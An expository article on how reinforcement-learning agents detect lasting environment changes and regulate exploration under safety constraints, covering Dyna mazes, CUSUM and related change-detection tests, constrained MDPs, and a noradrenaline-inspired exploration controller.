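# Exploration control and regime-change detection in safety-constrained reinforcement learning

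## Why a trained agent may need to explore again

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a chemical plant. At each step it observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat estimating values as the core of almost every algorithm they cover.

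An agent estimates values from its own experience, so it learns little about actions it does not take. Exploration means choosing actions for what the agent may learn from them, and exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best. Agents usually explore a great deal early in training and less as their estimates settle, which is sensible as long as the environment stays the same. But many environments change, for example when machinery wears or customers change their habits. An agent that stopped exploring long ago may then have to explore again, now in a running system where mistakes have real consequences. Exploration control means regulating how much an agent explores while it runs, and regime-change detection means noticing that the environment has changed permanently.

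### Two mazes that change

Two early maze experiments show the problem in its simplest form. Both used Dyna, a family of agents that Sutton introduced in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990). A Dyna agent learns a model of its environment by recording the state and reward that follow each action. Between real steps, it plans by taking imagined steps in that model. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested how three Dyna agents adapted to grid mazes whose layout changed partway through a run. Each agent moved up, down, left or right, earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and returned to the start after each success. It took ten imagined steps for every real one.

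In the blocking maze, a short path led to the goal. After 1,000 steps, Sutton closed it and opened a longer one elsewhere. The oldest of the three designs, Dyna-AHC, earned almost nothing from then on. The two newer ones, both versions of Dyna-Q, reliably found the other path after about 800 steps (averages over 50 runs). They needed no special mechanism to recover. The model still predicted reward along the old route, so the agent kept walking into the new wall, and each failure corrected the model until planning favoured a different direction. An agent tends to discover this kind of error, in which the model predicts more reward than the environment gives, by acting on the model's predictions.

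The shortcut maze produces the opposite error. At first it had only a long path, which all three agents learned. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shorter path and left the long one unchanged, so the agents could keep earning rewards at the same rate. Two of the three never found the shortcut. Their models still had a wall where the gap now was, and Sutton and Barto later pointed out that more planning with such a model only makes an agent less likely to check.

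### Ways of exploring

The simplest remedy is to choose some actions at random. An epsilon-greedy agent does this with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems (problems with a single state and, in this test, ten actions), with 1,000 choices in each. A purely greedy agent found the best action in only about a third of the problems. An agent with ε = 0.1 usually found it, but never chose it more than 91% of the time because it kept choosing at random after it had nothing left to learn.

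In the shortcut maze, random steps help very little. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, each move the policy does not favour has a probability of 0.025 per step. If the gap lies five such moves away, the chance of making them in a row is about one in a hundred million.

Optimism under uncertainty directs exploration at the actions about which the agent has least evidence. The upper-confidence-bound rule picks the action that maximises

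$$Q_t(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $Q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $c$ sets the strength of the effect. An alternative is to start every estimate far too high, so that each action disappoints in turn and the agent moves on to the next. Sutton and Barto warn that this second trick fails when the task changes, since the urge to explore comes from the starting values and wears off. The confidence bound also adapts badly. $N_t(a)$ counts trials from before a change as fully as trials from after it, so an action that the agent once tested thoroughly looks well understood even when the test results are out of date.

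Designers of agents that use neural networks often add an entropy bonus to the reward. This bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent therefore keeps some variety in its behaviour instead of settling on one action per state. The bonus does not depend on how long ago the agent last tried an action.

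Elapsed time is exactly what Dyna-Q+ uses, and Dyna-Q+ was the one agent that found the shortcut. For every action in every state it counts the steps τ since it last tried that action in the real maze. During planning it treats the action as if it brought a reward of

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $r$ is the reward in the model and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001 the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. It grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling. Because the bonus enters the planning, it also raises the value of states on the way to a neglected action, and the agent can plan a long walk to a distant corner for the purpose of testing it. Random moves almost never add up to such a walk.

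Sutton noticed that continual exploration slightly reduced Dyna-Q+'s reward during the 3,000 steps before the shortcut opened, and he expected it to do worse than plain Dyna-Q in any environment that never changes. Dyna-Q+ explores at a rate that its designer fixed in advance, whether or not the environment has changed. Sutton suggested that a higher-level learning process might adjust the exploration bonus to the variability of the environment. Most later work on the problem pursues some form of this idea, with the agent exploring little while things are stable and more once there is evidence of a change.

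### Regimes, transients and alarms

A regime is a period during which the environment's rewards and dynamics stay the same. A regime change is a lasting change from one regime to another, and the agent is not told when it happens. An environment made up of regimes with abrupt changes between them is called piecewise stationary. Both of Sutton's mazes are piecewise stationary, with one change each. Gradual drift, such as a pump wearing a little every day, has no single moment of change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers both cases with a variation budget, which adds up all the changes in rewards and dynamics from one episode to the next, so one large jump and many small steps can have the same total.

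A transient is a disturbance that passes by itself and leaves the old regime in place. Suppose the wall in the blocking maze had been removed after fifty steps. An agent that had already discarded its model would have lost a good policy unnecessarily. During those fifty steps, however, its observations would have been the same as if the wall were permanent, so no rule could have distinguished the two cases using the data alone. The agent has to wait or rely on an assumption about how long disturbances last.

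A change detector is a rule that monitors a stream of data and raises an alarm when the data's distribution seems to have changed. An alarm is false if no regime change has occurred, and the detection delay is the time between a regime change and the alarm. A more sensitive detector has a shorter delay but raises more false alarms. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) describes the statistical field of quickest change detection as seeking the shortest delay within a fixed limit on the probability of false alarms. A classic method is the CUSUM test, which accumulates evidence for a change over time. The response to an alarm is a separate choice. Many algorithms use a restart, in which the agent discards what it had learned and begins again.

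Detectors of this kind come from settings where the data arrive whatever anyone does, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. A detector on the reward stream would have worked well in the blocking maze but would never have detected the change in the shortcut maze, because the reward stream there stayed the same. Some algorithms therefore include probing, which is exploration scheduled to keep a change detector supplied with data.

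Dynamic regret measures what all of this costs. It is the reward that the agent loses compared with one that always knew the best policy for the current regime. For a run of $M$ episodes,

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(V^{*}_m(s_m) - V^{\pi_m}_m(s_m)\right),$$

where $s_m$ is the starting state of episode $m$, $V^{*}_m$ is the highest value that any policy could reach in the environment as it stands in that episode, and $V^{\pi_m}_m$ is the value of the policy that the agent actually used. As a rough illustration with undiscounted reward, suppose that the long route through the shortcut maze takes 15 steps and the new one 10. Over 3,000 steps an agent on the old route reaches the goal 200 times, an agent that always knew better reaches it 300 times, and the dynamic regret is 100, although the first agent's own record shows no decline at all. No algorithm can keep dynamic regret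 within a bound if the environment may change in any way whatever. The guarantees in this field therefore rest on assumptions such as piecewise stationarity or a limited variation budget.

Once the comparison is settled, the agent still has to decide which of its old data to trust. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt using the experience in their context, calls this the validity problem and describes the theory of it as less developed than the theory of dynamic regret. The problem matters most when the old data concern safety.

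### Three kinds of limit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason why a large negative reward may not prevent collisions. With a penalty of 100, an agent may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere, or if it misjudges the value of a situation it has not met. Most research on safe reinforcement learning therefore treats harm separately from reward.

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. A CMDP adds cost functions $c^{(1)},\dots,c^{(m)}$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement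 Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le d_i \quad\text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m.$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the expected value under policy $\pi$ of the discounted total $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$, where $r_t$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. $C_i(\pi)$ is the same expected value with the cost $c^{(i)}$ in place of the reward.

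A cost might be 1 when a robot falls and 0 otherwise, or it might be the fuel used in a step. A common method turns each cost into a penalty with a weight $\lambda_i$, which it raises while the cost exceeds its limit and lowers when the cost is below it. The costs should stay within their limits once the weights have settled, but may exceed them while the weights are still changing. Weights that suit one regime may also not suit the next.

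The limit in this formula applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a high cost in some runs. For example, a policy with zero cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining run has an expected cost of 1, which satisfies a limit of 1. This may be acceptable if the cost measures fuel use, but not if it measures pressure in a reactor vessel.

A stricter kind of constraint applies to every step, requiring $c(s_t,a_t)\le d$ to hold with certainty at each time $t$. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of drug doses, grid voltages and the torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the maximum once can do irreversible damage. A softer version, the chance constraint, requires only that the agent stay within the safe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations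 in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never greater than the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Limiting that expected number to 0.01 therefore guarantees a chance constraint with $\delta=0.01$, or at most a 1% chance of failure, though it usually makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

A limit can also be set relative to a baseline policy, a trusted existing policy that serves as a fallback or as a standard of performance. A typical rule requires that at every time $T$ the agent's total reward so far be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned. If α is 0.05 and the baseline would have earned 1,000 by now, the agent must have earned at least 950, so it can fall at most 50 short of the baseline while experimenting. The seven common formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare all use absolute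 thresholds instead. A relative limit suits a company that already runs an acceptable system and mainly fears making it worse, but it gives no protection if the baseline itself becomes dangerous.

### The conflict after a change

A wrong step in Sutton's mazes only wastes a little time. Many real environments contain traps, states from which no later action can recover, and conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume that there are none. Suppose, for example, that one move in the maze leads into a trap, and that a Dyna-Q+ agent's model correctly gives this move a reward of −100. With κ = 0.1, the bonus cancels the penalty after a million steps without a trial, and the agent's plans then begin to favour the trap. Removing the bonus for that move would prevent this, but the agent would then not find out if a regime change had made the move harmless and useful.

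A regime change makes safe exploration much harder, because the agent most needs to explore when its knowledge of what it can safely try is least reliable. It needs new data because its value estimates and model describe the old environment, but its estimates of constraint costs, its predictions of where actions lead and its baseline policy's track record also come from that environment. Some methods confine the agent to a safe set, the states or actions that current evidence certifies as safe. After a change, that evidence may be wrong without any sign of it.

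An agent that keeps its old policy instead of exploring may still break the safety limits under the new dynamics. Too much caution can also keep an agent from learning its task. In a small island world where the agent must stay out of the water, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that penalties for early failures led agents to policies that avoided the water but never completed the task. The paper also states that, for agents built on deep neural networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that no unsafe policy runs during training. If this is true of ordinary training, an agent that learns again in a live system needs limits that do not depend only on its own estimates.

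Anyone who designs a controller for this situation has to settle four questions:

1. Which signal does the controller watch? It may be reward, cost, the errors of a model, or, as in Dyna-Q+, only the time since each action was last tried.
2. What counts as a lasting change, as opposed to a transient?
3. What happens to exploration once the controller has decided that the change is real: how much does it increase, where, and for how long?
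4. Which limits apply while the agent explores, and do they still hold if what it learned in the old regime is wrong?

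## Telling a lasting change from a passing one

Statisticians were detecting changes in data long before reinforcement learning existed. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart gave factories control charts, which raise an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside fixed limits. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains that these charts are easy to use but slow to detect small changes, because they use only the latest measurement. E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) test of 1954 also uses earlier measurements and is still the starting point for most work on quickest change detection.

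### Page's CUSUM test

Suppose that the measurements $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are independent, with probability density $f_0$ in the old regime and $f_1$ in the new one. The log-likelihood ratio of a measurement,

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

is positive if the measurement is more likely under the new regime and negative if it is more likely under the old one. If the change happened at step $k$, the evidence for it by step $n$ is the sum of $\ell(x_k)$ to $\ell(x_n)$. Nobody knows $k$, so the test uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, with zero as the minimum:

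$$S_n = \max\left(0,\ \max_{1\le k\le n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\ell(x_i)\right).$$

It is not necessary to try every $k$ afresh at each step. Any sum that ends at step $n$ is a sum that ended at step $n-1$, possibly an empty one, plus $\ell(x_n)$. The largest is therefore $S_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)$, which gives the recursion

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\ S_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\right), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The test stores only the current score $S_n$ and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold $b$. The increments are negative on average in the old regime, so the score stays near zero, and positive on average after the change, so the score climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period before the change would build up a large negative total that new evidence would first have to cancel.

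Raising the threshold postpones false alarms far more than it delays detection. The mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ steps, while the average delay is roughly $b/D$. Here $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ell(x)$ in the new regime and measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. Multiplying the mean time to a false alarm by ten adds only about $2.3/D$ steps of delay. Halme and Koivunen also give a lower limit on the delay for every test. If the mean time to a false alarm is at least $\gamma$, the delay cannot be much less than $\ln\gamma/D$ when $\gamma$ is large.

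### A worked example

Let the mean of a signal move from 0 to 1, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then

$$\ell(x) = \frac{x^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = x - 0.5.$$

Each step adds −0.5 on average in the old regime and +0.5 in the new one. With a threshold of 5, a lasting change triggers an alarm after about ten steps. The mean time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least $e^5$, or about 148 steps, and David Siegmund's closer approximation gives about 940. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 3 would give a false alarm about every 740 steps and take 44 steps on average to detect the same change.

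Now suppose that the mean jumps to 2 for three steps and then returns to 0. Leaving noise aside, each disturbed step adds 1.5, so the score rises to 4.5, falls by 0.5 a step and is back at zero nine steps later without an alarm. Slightly different disturbances would fool the test:

| Disturbance | Highest score, ignoring noise | Alarm at threshold 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2 for 3 steps | 4.5 | No |
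| Mean 2 for 4 steps | 6.0 | Yes, at step 4 |
| Mean 2.2 for 3 steps | 5.1 | Yes, at step 3 |
| Mean 5.5 for 1 step | 5.0 | Yes, at once |
| Mean 1 for 9 steps | 4.5 | No |
| Mean 1 for 10 steps | 5.0 | Yes, at step 10 |

Noise makes these boundaries much less sharp. Over three steps at mean 2, a disturbance the table lists as harmless, the sum of the increments has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7, so the probability of an alarm by the third step is at least 0.38.

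CUSUM responds to the size of a change multiplied by its duration, so a brief, large change can set off the alarm sooner than a small, lasting one. A lasting shift to a mean of 0.4 gives an average increment of −0.1, so only noise can carry the score to the threshold, which takes about 60 steps on average. A burst of four steps at mean 2 sets off the alarm almost immediately.

Raising the threshold helps, but much less efficiently than it does against noise. To avoid an alarm during $d$ steps at mean 2, the test needs a threshold above $1.5d$, and it then takes more than $3d$ steps to detect a lasting shift to mean 1. For ten-step disturbances, the threshold must exceed 15, which makes the delay longer than 30 steps. A threshold of 15 already guarantees more than three million steps between false alarms caused by noise, far more than most applications need.

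### Lorden's and Shiryaev's criteria

CUSUM began as a practical device, and the theory of its optimality came later. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed minimising the worst-case average delay in detecting a change, subject to a minimum mean time to a false alarm. His worst case covers every possible time of change and every possible sequence of data before it. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion. For CUSUM, the worst time for a change is when the score is zero, because it must then rise the full distance to the alarm threshold.

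Lorden's criterion may be too pessimistic. A milder one, by Moshe Pollak, averages over the data before the change and takes the worst case only over the time of change. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) compares the two by supposing that an adversary chooses when the change happens. Lorden's criterion gives the delay if the adversary can see the data, and Pollak's gives the delay if the adversary knows only how well the test performs. Lorden's is therefore more natural if the change may depend on what has just happened in the system.

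Albert Shiryaev's criterion, from the 1960s, treats the time of change as random. In the basic version, a change that has not yet happened has a fixed probability ρ of happening at each step. The aim is to minimise the average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a limit α. The best test tracks the probability $p_n$ that the change has already happened. It first allows for a change since the last step, then applies Bayes' rule to the new measurement:

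$$\tilde p = p_{n-1} + (1-p_{n-1})\rho, \qquad p_n = \frac{\tilde p\,L}{\tilde p\,L + 1-\tilde p}, \qquad L=\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}.$$

The test stops when $p_n$ reaches a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated it for the same shift from 0 to 1, with ρ = 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 gave a false alarm in 12% of runs and an average delay of 6.9 steps. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced false alarms to 0.56% of runs but increased the average delay to 13.9 steps. A threshold of 0.999 reduced false alarms further, to 0.056%, with an average delay of 18.6 steps.

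When Halme and Koivunen tuned both kinds of test to the same mean time to a false alarm, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's test was faster if the change came later in the run. An agent that learns for a fixed number of steps may need another measure. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) limit the probability of any false alarm before the run ends. They measure delay by latency, a number of steps that the delay exceeds only with a small, chosen probability.

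All these formulations model permanent changes and leave out passing disturbances. CUSUM can therefore be optimal in Lorden's sense and still cause an agent to discard a good policy because of a four-step burst.

### Designs that model other kinds of change

Several later designs extend the model. They solve different problems, and only some of them are meant to ignore anything.

In Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, the transient is the beginning of a lasting change. After a line outage, for example, a power system passes through several short phases before it settles into a new state, and an operator wants to hear of the outage as early as possible. The dynamic CUSUM test keeps one score for each phase $i$:

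$$\Omega^{(i)}_n = \max\left(0,\ \Omega^{(1)}_{n-1},\dots,\Omega^{(i)}_{n-1}\right) + \ln\frac{f_i(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}.$$

The system moves through the phases in order, so each score can build on evidence from its own phase or any earlier one. The test raises an alarm when any score passes the threshold. A weighted version subtracts a penalty for each step in a transient phase and for each move to the next phase. These penalties allowed Zou and colleagues to prove a limit on false alarms that the unweighted test satisfies only under an extra condition.

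If lasting changes in the worked example always began with a surge to mean 2, the score for the surge would add $2x-2$ at each step, or 2 on average. It would pass the threshold of 5 at the third step, when ordinary CUSUM would be at 4.5. The dynamic test is faster because it counts the surge as evidence of an outage, but this also makes it more likely to raise a false alarm when a surge is not followed by an outage.

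Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, want to ignore a change that may itself be lasting. An accelerometer on a motor can reveal a failing bearing, but its readings also change when the motor goes from idle to active. An obvious solution is to detect the switch to active first and then look for a failure with a second test. However, any error in the first stage carries over to the second. Lau and Tay's test instead compares the best explanation with a failure to the best explanation without one:

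$$\Lambda(k,n) = \frac{\max\left\{\prod_{i=k}^{n} g(x_i),\ \prod_{i=k}^{n} g_a(x_i)\right\}}{\max_{k\le j\le n+1}\ \prod_{i=k}^{j-1} f(x_i)\prod_{i=j}^{n} f_a(x_i)}.$$

Here $f$ and $f_a$ are the densities for a healthy bearing when idle and active, and $g$ and $g_a$ are those for a faulty one. The denominator allows for the motor becoming active at any step $j$, so a switch to active increases the denominator and does not count as evidence of failure. The test raises an alarm if $\ln\Lambda(k,n)$ reaches the threshold for any $k$ within a recent window. It has no simple recursion like CUSUM's, and the window limits the computation. In simulations, the test outperformed the two-stage method.

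*Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where only one change occurs, which may be bad or merely confusing. An alarm for a confusing change counts as false. If the old mean is 0, the bad mean 1 and the confusing mean 2, the usual score, which compares bad with old, adds $x-0.5$ for each observation $x$. It climbs even faster after a confusing change than after a bad one. A second score, which compares bad with confusing, adds $1.5-x$. It falls on average after a confusing change, as it should, but climbs by an average of 1.5 a step throughout the old regime. Requiring both scores to be above their thresholds does not help, because after a long old regime the second score is so high that it is still above its threshold when a confusing change pushes the first score over its own.

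The S-CuSum procedure runs the scores one after the other, starting the bad-versus-confusing score from zero only after the bad-versus-old score has passed its threshold. With both thresholds at 5, it detects a bad change after about 20 steps, compared with 10 for ordinary CUSUM. After a confusing change, the bad-versus-confusing score stays near zero.

S-CuSum assumes that a confusing change is permanent, which can make it especially vulnerable to false alarms from a harmless change that is temporary. If the mean rose to 2 for only four steps, the bad-versus-old score would pass its threshold. Once the mean returned to 0, the bad-versus-confusing score would climb by 1.5 a step and trigger a false alarm about four steps later.

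Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, have the opposite aim, which is to catch a disturbance before it ends. If the disturbance is an attack, an alarm that comes after the attack has succeeded is useless. They therefore maximise the probability of detection within a fixed time rather than minimising the average delay.

They also replace the mean time to a false alarm with a limit on the probability of a false alarm within any $m$ steps, given that none has occurred so far. A mean, however high, doesn't rule out a high risk at a particular moment. For instance, a test that never raises a false alarm in its first 1,000 steps but almost always raises one soon afterwards has a mean above 1,000. Limiting the probability to 5% for any 100 steps also guarantees a mean of at least 1,901 steps.

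Even a passing change can violate an agent's safety limits, as when a brief pressure surge bursts a vessel. The agent therefore needs different thresholds for protecting the system and for relearning its policy. A sensitive detector can trigger a fallback to safe actions while a slower one determines whether the old policy is obsolete.

### When the new regime is unknown

All the tests so far require a distribution for the data after the change, which an agent in an unfamiliar situation seldom has. The generalised likelihood ratio test estimates this distribution from the data. Sargun and Koksal (2019), in *Separating an Outlier from a Change*, instead model the false alarms. Their information projection test uses Sanov's theorem from probability theory, by which a long run of unusual data that arises by chance almost always takes one particular form.

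For example, if a fair die averages 4.5 over many rolls instead of 3.5, the likeliest mixture is about 35% sixes, 24% fives and progressively fewer of the lower numbers, down to 5% ones. If the rolls are instead half fours and half fives, the average is still 4.5, but chance is a very poor explanation. Once the data have moved far enough from normal, the test compares them with the likeliest chance mixture. It starts again if they match and raises an alarm if they do not. Sargun and Koksal applied the method to climate records and found it highly unlikely that the warming of the last 30 years was a chance deviation. But the test would also raise an alarm for many transients, because a disturbance with a physical cause does not look like chance either.

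Ryan Adams and David MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid a single yes-or-no decision. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length $r$, the number of steps since the last change. If $H$ is the probability of a change at each step, every new measurement leads to two updates:

$$P(r_n=r+1,\,x_{1:n}) = P(r_{n-1}=r,\,x_{1:n-1})\;p(x_n\mid r)\,(1-H),$$

$$P(r_n=0,\,x_{1:n}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{n-1}=r,\,x_{1:n-1})\;p(x_n\mid r)\,H.$$

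In the first case, the run grows by one step, and in the second, it ends and the count returns to zero. The term $p(x_n\mid r)$ is the probability of the new measurement given only the last $r$ measurements. Dividing by the total over all run lengths gives the run-length posterior, a set of probabilities for how much of the recent data belongs to the current regime.

In the worked example, let $H$ be 0.01 and let the agent expect the mean of any new regime to be normally distributed around 0 with variance 4. Assume that the old mean is well established and ignore noise in the data. After three steps at 2, the odds are 0.71 to 1 that a new regime began with the first of them rather than that nothing changed. If the fourth measurement is also 2, the odds rise to 4.6 to 1. If it is 0, they drop to 0.17 to 1.

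If a suspected change turns out to be false, the run-length posterior can shift probability back to the hypothesis that the old regime never ended. An agent that has already deleted its old data cannot recover this way. But if a disturbance lasts long enough for the method to treat it as a new regime, the return to normal counts as another change, and the standard method relearns the old mean from scratch.

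### Hysteresis and dwell time

Control engineers face a related problem when a supervising program can switch among several ready-made controllers. The supervisor typically selects the controller whose model predicts the system's behaviour with the smallest error. If two errors are nearly equal, noise can make the supervisor switch back and forth rapidly, which can destabilise the system even if it would be stable under each controller alone.

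Hysteresis is a margin by which a rival controller must outperform the current one before the supervisor switches. The supervisor might require the rival's error to be at least 10% smaller. For exploration, the same idea requires two thresholds. An agent could start exploring when its CUSUM score rises above 5 and stop only when the score falls below 2, so that small fluctuations around 5 do not turn exploration on and off.

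Dwell time is a minimum period between switches. Suppose that under each controller, a deviation from the target is at most $c\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times its initial size after $t$ steps, where $c$ allows for initial growth and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. If each controller runs for more than $\ln c/\lambda$ steps, the deviation is smaller at each switch than at the one before. With $c=5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the minimum is about 16 steps. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that the minimum need only hold on average, which allows an occasional quick switch.

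Hysteresis filters out small transients, and a dwell time limits how often the system can react to the rest, but neither identifies a change as transient. A dwell time also keeps a mistaken switch in place until it ends, so an emergency fallback should be exempt from it.

### The cost of waiting

Each of these methods replaces some uncertainty about the change with an assumption that the designer has to supply:

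| Method | What the designer must know | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Old and new distributions | Time of the change |
| Dynamic and weighted CUSUM | Old distribution; number, order and distributions of the phases | Duration of each phase |
| Lau and Tay's test | Distributions for healthy and faulty, each when idle and active | Times of both changes |
| S-CuSum | Old, bad and confusing distributions | Which change occurs, and when |
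| Sokolov and colleagues' criterion | Old and disturbed distributions; how soon an alarm must come | Duration of the disturbance |
| Information projection test | Old distribution; a rough boundary between old and new | Exact new distribution |
| Bayesian online detection | Type of distribution; likely parameters; frequency of changes | Parameters of the new regime |
| Hysteresis and dwell time | Size of fluctuations; how fast each controller settles | Distribution of the data |

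If a transient has a recognisable distribution, a test can rule it out from the data. If it looks exactly like the start of a lasting change, as a temporary wall in the blocking maze would, the average delay in detecting a lasting change has a lower limit. Suppose that such transients last $d$ steps and that a detector may raise an alarm during at most a fraction α of them. The data from the first $d$ steps of a lasting change have the same distribution, so the detector raises an alarm during those steps in at most a fraction α of cases. In the rest it takes at least $d$ steps, so the average delay is at least $(1-\alpha)d$.

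For transients of 20 steps and α = 0.05, any method has an average delay of at least 19 steps. Waiting is the only way to establish that a change persists, so every filter against transients of this kind adds delay. The designer has to choose $d$ from knowledge of the system, such as how long a sensor fault or a surge in demand usually lasts.

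## A controller modelled on the brain's noradrenaline system

Whereas a statistical test ends in an alarm, animals seem to adjust more gradually, behaving more variably while a task goes badly and settling again once they find something that works. One proposed mechanism involves the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine). Noradrenaline is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how strongly neurons respond to their other inputs. The locus coeruleus supplies virtually all of the noradrenaline in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007, *Should I stay or should I go?*).

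In the 1990s, Gary Aston-Jones and colleagues recorded from these neurons while monkeys performed a simple detection task and found two firing modes. In the phasic mode, the neurons fire at a moderate rate most of the time but burst when a target appears, and the monkey makes almost no mistakes. In the tonic mode, the baseline rate is higher and the bursts are weak or absent. The monkey then reacts more slowly and responds more often to the wrong stimulus.

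In their adaptive gain theory, published in 2005, Aston-Jones and Jonathan Cohen interpret the phasic mode as exploitation and the tonic mode as exploration. A burst of noradrenaline strengthens the response to the event that triggered it, whereas a constantly high level strengthens responses to everything, including irrelevant events and noise. According to the theory, frontal brain regions that track costs and rewards determine which mode prevails.

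### The reversal task and the network

McClure, Gilzenrat and Cohen (2005), in *An exploration-exploitation model based on norepinepherine and dopamine activity*, turned these ideas into a working controller. They simulated an experiment in which monkeys saw either a vertical or a horizontal bar. Responding to the target bar earned fruit juice (a reward of 1 in the model), responding to the other bar brought a time-out (−0.1), and not responding brought nothing. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the experimenters occasionally swapped the bars' roles without warning, and each swap was a regime change. The monkeys' neurons switched from phasic to tonic firing after a swap and slowly returned to phasic firing as the animals learned the new target. The monkeys were more than 90% accurate and still adapted to each reversal within 50 trials.

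The model is a small neural network with two input units, one for each bar. They feed two integrator units, which accumulate evidence and inhibit each other, and these feed two response units. The network responds when a response unit's output crosses a threshold. Noise affects both the integrator and the response units, whose output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x-b)}},$$

where $x$ is the unit's activity, $b$ is a bias and $g$ is the gain. The gain rises with the simulated output of the locus coeruleus. In the tonic mode it is high all the time, which makes it more likely that noise alone will push a unit over the threshold.

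Learning depends on a second neuromodulator, dopamine, which represents the difference between received and expected reward. After each response, the network changes the strength of the connections that produced it by 0.3 times this difference. McClure and colleagues kept the strength of the connections between integrator and response units at 0.8 or above. Without this minimum, the response units were too inactive after a reversal for the network ever to find the new target.

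### Two running averages of conflict

The controller watches two signals, reward and response conflict. Conflict is high when both response units are active together. If the vectors $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ list the two units' outputs at each moment of a trial, the conflict is

$$K = \frac{Y_1\cdot Y_2}{\|Y_1\|\,\|Y_2\|}.$$

Because outputs are never negative, $K$ lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the two outputs rise and fall in proportion, even when one is much weaker than the other.

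After every trial, the controller updates a fast average of conflict, a slow one and an average of reward:

$$K_S \leftarrow 0.8\,K_S + 0.2\,K, \qquad K_L \leftarrow 0.95\,K_L + 0.05\,K, \qquad R \leftarrow (1-\varepsilon_R)R + \varepsilon_R\, r.$$

The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon_R$. The three averages then set the firing mode $C$:

$$C = \sigma(K_S)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(K_L)\bigr)\,\sigma(R), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6x}}.$$

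A high $C$ favours phasic firing, and a low $C$ favours tonic firing, which means more exploration. The two conflict terms have opposing effects. The table shows their product over a series of trials with $K=1$, starting from zero conflict. It omits $R$, which stays fixed.

| Fully conflicted trials in a row | $K_S$ | $K_L$ | $\sigma(K_S)$ | $1-\sigma(K_L)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
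| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

A brief error therefore makes the agent explore less, and a lasting one makes it explore more. Cohen and colleagues connect this to how people tend to try harder at what they were doing after an occasional mistake, but give up and try something else after a long run of poor results.

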